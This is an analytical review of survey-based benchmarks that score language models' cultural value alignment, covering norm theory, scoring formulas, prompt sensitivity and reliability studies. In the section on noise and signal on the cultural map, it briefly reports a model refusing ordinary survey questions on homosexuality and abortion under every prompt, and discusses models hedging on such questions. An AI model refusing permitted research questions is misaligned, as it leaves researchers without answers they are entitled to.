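# Survey-based benchmarks of cultural value alignment and the practice they miss

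## Values, norms and practices, and what surveys ask about

A survey-based benchmark scores a language model by how closely its answers to survey questions match those of human respondents. The human answers usually come from a value survey, a standard questionnaire that asks samples of people in many countries what they believe, approve of or find important. When the match for a country is close, researchers often describe the model as culturally aligned with that country. But people's answers can differ from the way they live, and what a match can show depends on how large that difference is.

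Roadside checks in Nigeria are a well-documented case of practice differing from norms. *Collective Action on Corruption in Nigeria* (Hoffmann and Patel, 2017) reports a survey of about 600 households in each of six states and the capital, Abuja. In Enugu State, more than 90 percent of respondents considered it wrong and illegal for an officer to ask a motorist for a direct payment in place of the official penalty. Yet interviewees in Enugu and five other cities said that drivers of commercial passenger vehicles routinely carry small bundles of banknotes to give officers at each checkpoint.

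Nobody counted payments at the roadside, so the evidence on conduct is also testimony, but drivers' reasons for paying make it easy to believe. An accused motorist typically loses the vehicle until he has paid the fine at a designated bank and taken the receipt to the agency's office. He can avoid a 10,000-naira fine with a bribe of 5,000 naira or less, and passengers eager to move on press him to pay. A driver can therefore condemn the demand for a bribe and still pay it without contradicting himself.

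### Four terms at one checkpoint

A stated value is what people say they approve of or find important when asked. The Enugu respondents expressed one when they condemned the officer's request. The word "value" by itself is broader. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025), a study of how GPT-4 reasons about social norms, cites a definition of values as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviours, ranked by importance, that can guide how people evaluate things. An interviewer learns only the part of these beliefs that a respondent puts into words.

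An injunctive norm is a group's shared view of what people ought to do in a situation. Motorists and officers at the checkpoint are two such groups. Hoffmann and Patel found no norm among motorists that one should give bribes, but they did find a norm among officers of asking for them. Seniors expect juniors to collect, the money goes up the ranks, and an officer who abstains risks being isolated, demoted or removed from the post.

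A descriptive norm is what people in a situation commonly do, or what others believe they do. In Hoffmann and Patel's interpretation, motorists pay partly because they see other motorists paying.

Practice means what members of a community regularly do, together with the shared understanding that lets them make sense of it. At the checkpoint, it includes the bundled notes, the going rate for each agency (which most commercial drivers apparently know), and the officer's power to prolong the official procedure until drivers would rather pay the bribe. A visitor who saw a banknote passed through a car window could record the event correctly and still not know whether it was a toll, a fine, a gift or a bribe. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, makes a similar point with an imaginary motorcycle club whose members all wear a red bandanna. If everyone else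 vanished, the last member could still wear one, but it would no longer signal anything to anyone.

### Expecting others to act and expecting them to approve

The current distinction between the two kinds of norm comes largely from social psychology. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued that research on norms had produced mixed results because it failed to separate what most people do from what most people approve of. The two are easy to confuse because they often coincide, but they influence behavior for different reasons. People take what others do as evidence of what works, and they expect praise or punishment depending on what others approve of.

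They tested the idea by observing littering in the parking garage of a university hospital, which had no bins. They tucked a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and watched from hiding what 139 returning visitors did with it. For two hours at a time, the floor was either clean or strewn with wrappers, cups and cigarette butts. Visitors dropped the handbill 11 percent of the time in the clean garage and 41 percent of the time in the littered one. Some of them had just passed an accomplice who threw a handbill on the ground, which drew their attention to the floor. In that group, 6 percent littered in the clean garage and 54 percent in the littered one, compared with 14 and 32 percent of visitors whom the accomplice had simply walked past.

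Cialdini and colleagues relied on earlier work showing that disapproval of littering is strong and widespread in the United States, and did not ask these visitors for their own views. If visitors to the garage shared that disapproval, a value survey would have recorded the same answer on both floors, even though littering differed almost fourfold depending on what other people seemed to have done there.

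According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Bicchieri bases the distinction on the beliefs of the person who follows the norm. People prefer to conform to a social norm provided that they expect others to conform (an empirical expectation) and expect others to think that people ought to conform (a normative expectation). Both expectations differ from a person's own opinion of the behaviour. Bicchieri regards "I did not pay my dues because I know nobody pays", which appeals to an empirical expectation, as a perfectly reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm. The fact that others broke a moral rule does not excuse anyone for breaking it.

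Expectations can also be wrong. In Enugu, where nine in ten condemned the officer's request, half said their fellow citizens thought officers should make it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. The Encyclopedia gives an older example from a 1972 study. Every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Chatham House's *How harnessing public disapproval can enable collective action against corruption* describes a similar pattern for bribery in Nigerian courts. Most respondents to a later household survey found it unacceptable, saw it as common and commonly accepted, and often underestimated how many of their neighbours disapproved.

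These expectations may predict conduct better than personal opinions do. Bicchieri writes that many studies fail to find the expected correlation between people's own normative beliefs and their behaviour, even for something as basic as honesty, and that behaviour correlates more reliably with what people think their group approves of. The Encyclopedia, however, describes the evidence on personal beliefs as mixed, and adds that the older studies did not carefully separate them from beliefs about what others approve of. The best known of those studies, Richard LaPiere's 1934 report, contrasted widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States with the tolerant treatment he had seen Chinese people receive.

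Watching what people do would not be enough to identify their norms either. Most people brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect others to, so a regular habit need not rest on a norm. A norm can also exist when people evade it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that nobody could claim a share of the catch. An observer who only counted shared meals would have wrongly concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing.

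### The questionnaires

The World Values Survey is the survey that appears most often in this literature. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that it has collected the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981. Its seventh wave, dated 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, documentation from the German data archive GESIS. The survey set national teams a target of 1,200 adults, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and at least 1,500 in large, diverse countries such as China and the United States. These targets are effective sample sizes, which account for the precision lost when a survey draws respondents in clusters. Interviewers asked the questions in person in most countries, while Japan, Australia and New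 Zealand used the post. In Nigeria, the fieldwork ran for five weeks from December 2017, in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

One block of questions bears directly on the checkpoint. Respondents rate a list of actions on a ten-point scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures, lists the actions in the 2010–2012 wave, which included dodging a fare, cheating on taxes, divorce, abortion and wife-beating. The item on corruption, reproduced in the Quality of Government Institute's *Justifiable*, reads "Someone accepting a bribe in the course of their duties." About 80 percent of the 56,644 people who got the question in the survey's fourth wave answered "never justifiable", calculated from the figures in IHSN's *Justifiable* (2021), a page of the International Household Survey Network's catalogue.

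Respondents to that item judge bribe-taking in general, but Nigerians make finer distinctions. Most of Hoffmann and Patel's respondents thought that staff at a public hospital should ask for payment for a bed that is officially free. Few thought it wrong, although most knew it was illegal. To capture such distinctions, the researchers avoided the word "bribe", described specific situations, and asked separately what respondents had done, what they thought of it, what they believed others did, and what they believed others approved of.

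Several other instruments turn up in work on language models:

- The Integrated Values Surveys join the long-run files of the World Values Survey to those of its European counterpart, as the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* explains. The result covers 1981 to 2022.
- The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, runs the Global Attitudes Survey on current world affairs. Its polls of Americans supplied the 1,498 questions of OpinionQA, an early benchmark that Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, treat as the foundation of the field.
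- Geert Hofstede's questionnaire grew out of surveys of IBM employees around 1970. Researchers convert the answers into country scores on a few dimensions, among them individualism against collectivism, and power distance, meaning how far people accept that power is unequal.
- Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires have respondents rate values such as tradition or achievement as guiding principles in their lives, or say how much they resemble the person in a short written portrait.

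The questions in all of these fall into a few types, and the types reach different things.

| Type of question | Example | What an answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Is it ever justifiable to accept a bribe on duty? | A stated value |
| Importance | How important is it to you to have interesting work? | A stated value |
| Trust | Can you trust most people? How much confidence do you have in the police? | A belief about other people or institutions |
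| Own behaviour | How often do you attend religious services? | Practice, by the respondent's own account |
| Others' behaviour | How often do ordinary people have to pay a bribe to get a service? | A descriptive norm, as the respondent perceives it |

Most World Values Survey questions are about approval, importance, trust or political opinion. Almost all of the questions in Hofstede's and Schwartz's questionnaires are about importance and preference. In all of these surveys, only a minority of questions are about conduct, such as attending services, praying, voting or signing a petition. The bribe-paying question in the last row comes from a short block on corruption in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, and there are few others like it. Even the answers about conduct are self-reports, because interviewers don't observe what respondents do.

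Surveys almost never ask what respondents think *others* approve of, although Bicchieri considers that belief the better guide to behaviour. Analysts who want to infer a country's injunctive norms from such data usually have to add up personal opinions instead. In Enugu, this method would show near-unanimous disapproval of the officer's request, even though half the respondents believed their neighbours accepted it.

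### Why developers began with surveys

Researchers wanted to measure cultural fit because of how developers build and sell language models. Liu and colleagues point out that the training text is mostly English and mostly by Western writers, and that the model receives it as a single stream without information about who wrote it. The same model then serves users everywhere. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that a model that misjudges a group's opinions could lead to discrimination against that group in uses such as hiring systems, grant evaluation, public chatbots and teaching tools. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes models that stand in for members of a particular population to simulate their values and opinions, a use that depends directly on cultural fit.

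Surveys already had much of what a test needs before anyone used them to test models. The World Values Survey's data are free, and its samples aim to represent whole countries, unlike collections of web pages or volunteers. Its answers are fixed options with numbers attached, so a researcher can ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with people's by formula. Czolgowski and Iyasele give this format as a main reason for the survey's popularity. The alternatives cost money and cover fewer countries. To study norms in stories, Liu and colleagues paid 88 people $20 to $25 an hour to write down the norms in 80 film plots, then recruited 56 more to judge the results, and the study covered four countries.

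The free data are also getting old. Wave 7 interviews in the United States ended in May 2017. Zhang and colleagues were still measuring models against that wave in September 2026, as were Czolgowski and Iyasele. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*.

Liu and colleagues observe that surveys of values implicitly assume that people behave in line with the values they report, and a newer survey wave would still rest on that assumption. They largely accept it for human respondents, allowing for social desirability bias (the tendency to give answers that make one look good), but not for a language model, which has no consistent persona behind its answers.

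## How a model is scored against a survey, and what the score is taken to show

To score a model against a survey, a researcher turns some of the survey's questions into prompts and compares the model's answers with the answers people gave. OpinionQA did this for groups of Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to whole countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

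Two other studies shaped much of the later work. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used ten questions to place models on a map of national cultures. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) used 30 questions and compared the model's answers with those of individual respondents in Egypt and the United States.

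The choice of questions limits what a score can cover. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, took 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They left out questions about a country's own parties and institutions, the respondent's health or satisfaction with life, and the local neighbourhood. This was reasonable because such questions make little sense to a model or don't carry over between countries, but it removed some of the questions closest to daily life.

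### Prompts and answers

The simplest prompt is the survey question as written, which elicits the model's default answer. When Durmus and colleagues did this with an Anthropic model, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

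Adding a country prompt ("How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?") had more effect, but it could overshoot. About 31 percent of Russians told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 percent of the time by default and 73.9 percent of the time when asked how a Russian would respond.

AlKhamissi and colleagues matched 303 Egyptian respondents with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status, and prompted the model to answer as each person in turn. They asked every question in four wordings, drew five answers to each wording and kept the most common one.

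Researchers also differ in what they count as the model's answer. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, so Durmus and colleagues could record the probability of each option directly. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) instead asked models to state what share of a population would choose each option. They cite earlier work in which this approach matched human data best. Czolgowski and Iyasele report from the same earlier work that models that describe a group's opinions accurately often fail to reproduce them when answering as one respondent at a time. A good score from stated percentages is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond when someone from the surveyed country asks it for advice.

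### Comparing the answers

GlobalOpinionQA compares the country's shares with the model's by Jensen-Shannon distance. Let p be the country's share for an option, q the model's share, and m the average of the two. The score for one question is

score = 1 − √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

where the sums run over the answer options and an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. Identical shares score 1, and shares with no option in common score 0. A country's alignment score is the average over all questions.

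Suppose a country's answers to a four-option question are (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). Model A gives (0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05), so the averages are (0.475, 0.325, 0.15, 0.05). The two sums come to 0.00236 and 0.00232. Their average is 0.00234, and its square root is 0.048. Subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.95.

Model B always picks the first option. The averages are now (0.75, 0.15, 0.075, 0.025) and the sums are 0.208 and 0.415. The mean of the two sums is 0.311, its square root is 0.558, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.44. Each model's most common answer matches the country's, but only A reproduces the minority views.

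Other rules score the same answers differently. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses GlobalOpinionQA but checks only whether the model's answer matches the most common human one, and A and B tie on this test. Many studies use the Wasserstein distance, a practice Czolgowski and Iyasele trace to OpinionQA. It measures how much of the model's answer distribution would have to move, and by how many steps along the scale, to match the country's. The distance is divided by its largest possible value (the number of options minus one), and the result is subtracted from 1 to give the score.

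| Model | Answers | Jensen-Shannon score | Wasserstein score | Most common answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Yes |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Even spread | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.75 | No single top answer |

The last row represents a model that has no information about the country and spreads its answers evenly. It still scores 0.69 or 0.75, so a score of 0.7 on a question like this one is not evidence of cultural knowledge.

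The main difference between the two distances is that only the Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees, a model that always answers "agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" both get a Jensen-Shannon score of 0. On a four-point scale, the model that answers "agree" gets a Wasserstein score of 0.67, and the one that answers "strongly disagree" gets 0.

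### A position on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues represented each model as a single point on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries along two axes. One axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation, quality of life), and the other runs from traditional to secular values. The map is based on answers to ten survey questions about happiness, trust, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, priorities for the nation, and the qualities children should learn.

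The researchers ran a principal component analysis on the survey answers, which finds the weighted combinations of items that capture the most variation. They kept two combinations, PC1 and PC2, and rescaled them to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's point is the average of its respondents' points. The same weights convert the model's answers into a point, and the straight-line distance between the two points measures how poorly they match. Without a country prompt, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. A country prompt reduced the distance to Jordan to 0.36 but increased the distance to Finland to 2.43. Across 107 countries and territories, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71 percent of them.

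The map loses a good deal of information. Its axes capture 39 percent of the variation in the ten answers, so a model can land on a country's point even when its answers to several questions differ from those of the country's people. Because each country's point is an average, a country divided between two extremes can also share a point with one where nearly everybody is moderate.

### How researchers use the scores now

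Early studies used these scores to find out which countries a model resembled, and later studies do the same with newer models and other questionnaires. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By default, most models' answers leaned towards those of the United States. Prompting them for a specific country moved seven of the eight closer to that country's culture, although the models had trouble with Japan and China.

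Researchers have also made the score a target to optimise. In *WorldValuesBench*, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) turned the answers of 94,728 World Values Survey participants into more than 20 million examples in which a model must predict a rating from a person's demographic details. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes software for finding prompts that bring a model closer to a country's point on the map. The average fit improved, but the method still failed for some countries. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes a way to predict the spread of opinion in a population and evaluates it mainly by Jensen-Shannon distance on 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions and 131 countries.

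A model's score can depend on how the country prompt is worded. Wedgwood and colleagues compared telling a model that the user comes from a country, asking it to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict such a person's answer. These prompts brought GPT-5.4's answers closer to the survey by 0.007, 0.031 and 0.073 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while all three prompts made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's score. Stating only the user's country, which is the closest of the three to ordinary use, helped least in all four models and made the match slightly worse for Qwen3-235B.

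A good match can also be out of date. Daryani and colleagues tested four recent models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries with at least three surveys each. The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed positions, but lagged them by several years. They rarely reproduced a country's change of direction.

### What a country average hides

A model can score well in each country and still miss the differences between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used six World Values Survey questions to calculate the error of a model that gave the same averaged answers for all six countries in the study. That error was only 9.3 percent of the median error of the actual simulations, so erasing every national difference would add much less error to the usual score than models' existing mistakes do. The method that most often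 had the lowest error, which builds detailed personas, kept only 14 to 59 percent of the real divergence between countries. Plain country prompts inflated the divergence to between 184 and 501 percent of its real size.

Differences within countries are at least as important. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model each question 20 times in English and kept its most common answer. To score a respondent on a question, they divided the gap between the respondent's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. They averaged these scores over questions to measure each person's alignment with each model.

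Country of residence alone explained between 7.3 percent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in these individual scores. Adding 15 characteristics, including education, income and religion, raised the figure to 42.8 percent at most. Country and these characteristics therefore left more than half of the variation unexplained.

Agreement still varied by country, with a gap of 0.09 between Sweden, where it was highest, and Bulgaria, where it was lowest. The widest gap for any other single characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. Differences in the countries' social make-up do not explain the country gap, since reweighting the samples to even them out barely changed the results. But country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models on 21 items from Schwartz's questionnaire, which ask about abstract values.

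The scoring rule may account for some of the differences between models, because the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall scores, and Wightman and colleagues single out these two for tending to answer at the middle.

Scoring against individuals can even reward a model for ignoring minorities. AlKhamissi and colleagues use a "soft" score that gives partial credit for near misses. They divide the gap between the two answers by one less than the number of options, then subtract the result from 1. In the country from the worked example, a model that always gave the first option would score 0.75 on average, while one that drew answers at random in the country's exact proportions would score about 0.70.

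This may help explain why six small open-weight models (models anyone can download) gained alignment but lost diversity when Zhang and colleagues trained them on answers from the World Values Survey. They used the soft score to measure alignment with 80 respondents in each of 14 countries, and measured diversity by how much answers differed between personas from different countries. Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11, while the figure for real respondents was 37.9.

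After training, the models largely stopped distinguishing between respondents. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the models answered "do not trust very much" every time. On a four-point scale, that answer still earns two-thirds of the credit for every respondent who chose "somewhat".

These results come from models with at most nine billion parameters and a single training method, so larger models may behave differently. Each model lost diversity as training raised its alignment score, but the trained models with higher alignment were not reliably less diverse than the others.

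### From matching a survey to fitting a way of life

Researchers seldom argue outright that a model that matches a survey also fits how a community lives, but their definitions of culture suggest it. Tao and colleagues describe culture as a way of life that people learn and pass on, and then measure it with ten questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite a definition that includes customs and habits, and treat similar answers as "a proxy for the degree of a model's knowledge of a particular culture". The inference from matching a survey to fitting a way of life depends on five premises.

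1. The model's answers express a stable tendency. They would stay much the same if the researcher reworded the prompt, and the same tendency would appear in ordinary use. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that a change of tone alone could move a model by 2.4 units on the cultural map. Tao and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that survey answers predict how a model behaves in everyday conversations.
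2. Respondents report candidly. If they give the interviewer the respectable answer, a model that matches them has matched the respectable answer.
3. The questions mean the same everywhere. When an Egyptian and a Swede both say that more respect for authority would be good, they must have roughly the same thing in mind.
4. Stated values go with conduct. They did not at the checkpoints in Enugu, where drivers paid officers in a state that overwhelmingly condemned the officers' requests.
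5. General values settle particular cases. Someone who says that taking a bribe is never justifiable must still decide whether a hospital worker's request for money for a free bed counts as one.

If any of these fails, a high score no longer supports the conclusion, and a low score may mislead too. Suppose a model had learned about the checkpoints from drivers' accounts and answered that officers may ask for payment. It would lose points against the Enugu survey, although it might reflect what happens on the road better than a model that scored well.

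Weaker claims need fewer premises. "The model can predict poll results" needs only part of the first premise, that the predictions hold up when the prompt changes. Respondents need not be candid, because a good forecast of a poll includes their evasions. The model must, however, be predicting the results rather than recalling them, a condition that is not on the list. Wightman and colleagues consider it very likely that current models have memorised World Values Survey questions and results, which is one reason they chose a different survey.

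The claim that a model knows what people in a country value also requires that respondents answered candidly and, for comparisons between countries, that the questions meant the same thing in each. The claim does not yet cover conduct. If a survey score were its only evidence, a company that wants a chatbot to give Enugu drivers usable advice about the next checkpoint would need all five premises to hold.

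## Whether a model's survey answers are stable enough to interpret

The first premise was that a model's survey answers express a stable tendency. Psychologists treat this as a question of reliability, which means that repeating a measurement gives about the same result. Validity means that the result measures what people take it to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms of reliability. Scores should be similar on different occasions, they should be similar under equivalent wordings, and answers to several questions about one trait should be consistent with each other.

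A measure can't be valid without being reliable. Lin's example is a thermometer that reads 98.6, 103.2 and 95.1 degrees Fahrenheit for the same healthy person, and so can't detect a fever. A measure's observed correlation with any outcome also can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can have a correlation of at most 0.63. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, as when a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives its maximum reading every time.

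Setting the temperature (which controls randomness) to zero is an easy way to make a model look reliable. The model then always picks the most probable next word, so repeated runs give nearly identical answers. Lin warns that this setting may also be the least typical of ordinary use.

### Changes of format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind survey-based benchmarks and tested each on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

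- Stability: the measured alignment survives changes to the test that leave its meaning alone.
- Extrapolability: alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can make a model represent a particular culture reliably.

In one test of stability, models answered 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The prompts differed only in whether the options ran in ascending or descending order, and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. These format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore easily mistake the effect of reversing the options for a cultural difference.

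Most of the instability seems to come from how the answer options are presented. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) applied seven kinds of change to prompts for four model families and recorded how often each model gave its own most common answer. On opinion questions, that share was 0.888 when they paraphrased the prompt and 0.328 when they reordered the options. For comparison, a model that always picked the first option would score 0.25 if each of four options took a turn in first place. Across all the changes, the models were less consistent on opinion questions (0.787) than on factual ones (0.849).

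In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), human respondents gave the same answer across paraphrases of a question about 85 percent of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. A model meant to imitate respondents can therefore be too consistent. The order of the options still affected these models, though the size and direction of the effect varied between them.

### Noise and signal on the cultural map

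Nguyen and Ahmad tested the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map on 12 models. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures how much the model's answer varies over ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds. σ_prompt measures how much it varies over 30 versions of the instructions, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". σ_culture measures how much the 12 models' average answers to that question differ. A ratio above 1 means one model's answers vary more than the 12 models' averages do.

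Refusals made 3 of the 120 model-question pairs unusable. Among the remaining 117, the ratio was above 1 for 49 pairs and above 2 for 14, with a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56. It was above 1 on six questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the average distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and a country when the model was given no country prompt. Qwen2.5-3B never moved more than 0.11 units.

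The weak point of this design is the denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal. It measures the spread between models and uses no human answers. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, a slight variation in one model's answers would push its ratio above 1, even on a question that sharply divides Sweden from Egypt. If the models differed for reasons unrelated to culture, the ratio would look reassuringly low. The 49 pairs show that a model is often hard to tell apart from other models on a given question, but not whether its answers are steady enough to tell which country it resembles. Khan and colleagues' yardstick is better suited to that second question because it comes from human data.

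The numerator is also conservative. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so under the usual rule two standard deviations of 0.6 combine to about 0.85. The formula adds them to get 1.2, which Nguyen and Ahmad chose as an upper bound. Some of the 49 pairs would probably have ratios below 1 under the usual rule.

A model's answers can also be unstable when the ratio is low. The median ratio across models was only 0.57 for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer from the first prompt under 25 of the other 29. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer this question, and the one on abortion, under all 30 prompts. Such questions account for much of the separation between countries on the map, so safety training can make a model harder to place on it.

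*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a later comparison using newer models, found more encouraging results. Two runs of the same model chose different options 13 percent of the time on average, compared with 22 percent for runs of two different models. Disagreement between runs of the same model ranged from 5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. At least for the most consistent models, then, survey answers reflect something characteristic of the model.

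### From a few questions to a whole culture

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had models complete Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries. They grouped the countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. They measured how well the groupings agreed with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance.

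Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more, though part of that rise is automatic, because a larger set shares more dimensions with the full one. Human survey data behaved in much the same way, so the result points to a weakness of short questionnaires more than a defect in models. In both human and model answers, a country's position on one dimension does little to predict its position on the rest.

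To test steerability, they asked models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Software that searched for better prompts, using half the questions for training, cut this ratio to 1.94. On this measure, another country's answers would usually be closer to a given country's than the answers of a model prompted to represent it.

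The comparison is probably too strict a test for the models. GlobalOpinionQA contains only national totals, which summarise many people's answers, while a model run at temperature zero gives something closer to one person's answers. National averages differ less from each other than individuals do, so any single respondent might also look distant by this test.

### User, persona and forecast

Wedgwood and colleagues collected 21,008 responses from four models, covering 13 combinations of language and country. Alignment scores differed depending on whether the prompt told the model the user's country, had it play a persona or asked it for a forecast. Forecasting gave the highest scores for three of the four models.

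The prompts changed GPT-5.4's answers much more than they improved alignment with the survey. Telling the model the user's country shifted its answers by 0.166 on average, more than 20 times the resulting gain in alignment. The forecasting prompt shifted them by 0.261, between three and four times the gain, and still left a gap of 0.270 between the model's answers and the survey's.

Forecasts improved most where countries clearly differ. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science, but its average gains for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were only 0.010 to 0.025. Questions about trust in institutions remained difficult. Gemini also improved, but it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the forecasting prompts.

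Not all of this is instability, because the three prompts are different requests. A Jordanian who mentions where she lives may or may not want the answer most Jordanians would give, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on that. The practical difficulty is applying a score from one use to another.

### When the model doesn't have to choose

Forcing a model to choose can produce a preference that disappears when the answer format changes. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two options and reported that it valued the lives of people from some countries more than others. Khan and colleagues ran similar comparisons for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer and also found a ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time. A claim about the model's values shouldn't depend on whether the researcher offered a neutral answer, even though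 that answer isn't necessarily the truer one.

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, compared four formats using Hofstede's questionnaire and the ten questions behind the cultural map. They prompted five models to answer as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. Two formats used the survey's options, one in the original order and one in reverse. The other two presented a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable" and asked the model either to take a clear stance or to express itself freely. GPT-4o matched the free text to a survey option, and its choices agreed with a manual check about 96 percent of the time.

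On the cultural-map questions in English, reversing the options raised the soft alignment score in 10 of the 15 model-country pairs and lowered it in five. For Bangladesh, GPT-4o's score fell from 85.0 to 61.9 out of 100 while Mistral Large 2's rose from 56.7 to 75.6, so no fixed correction could undo the effect for both models.

One of the two free-text formats gave the best soft score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, including all five for the United States. The exceptions were three models for Bangladesh and two for Germany. Llama 3.3's score for Germany rose from 57.2 with the original options to 75.0 when it could answer freely. On Hofstede's questionnaire, free answers in Bengali often correlated negatively with the human results, partly because of the prompt language.

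Kabir and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests can understate alignment. That may be right, but free answers may also score higher because the soft score is lenient towards the middle of the scale, where a hedged paragraph is likely to fall. With only ten questions, one changed answer can also move the average noticeably.

Kabir and colleagues' explanation of evasive answers is more speculative. Between 5 and 7 percent of free-form answers for Germany and the United States matched no survey option, often because the model called religion or abortion a private matter. There were no such answers for Bangladesh or for the Philippines, which they added as a check. They suggest that the evasions reflect societies that leave such matters to the individual. Safety training could explain why a model hedges at all, but it less easily explains why the model didn't hedge for Bangladesh or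 the Philippines.

### What averaging and forecasting repair

Defenders of survey-based benchmarks can reply that much of this instability comes from poor technique. If one prompt is noisy, researchers can use many and average the results. In *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), varying the prompt across six templates had a measurable effect, but a small one compared with the effects of topic and type of population. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) found that eight models gave the same answer to all five versions of a dilemma in 57 to 69 percent of cases. It also found that at least three versions always agreed, but this adds little support because five answers to a two-option question must include at least three alike.

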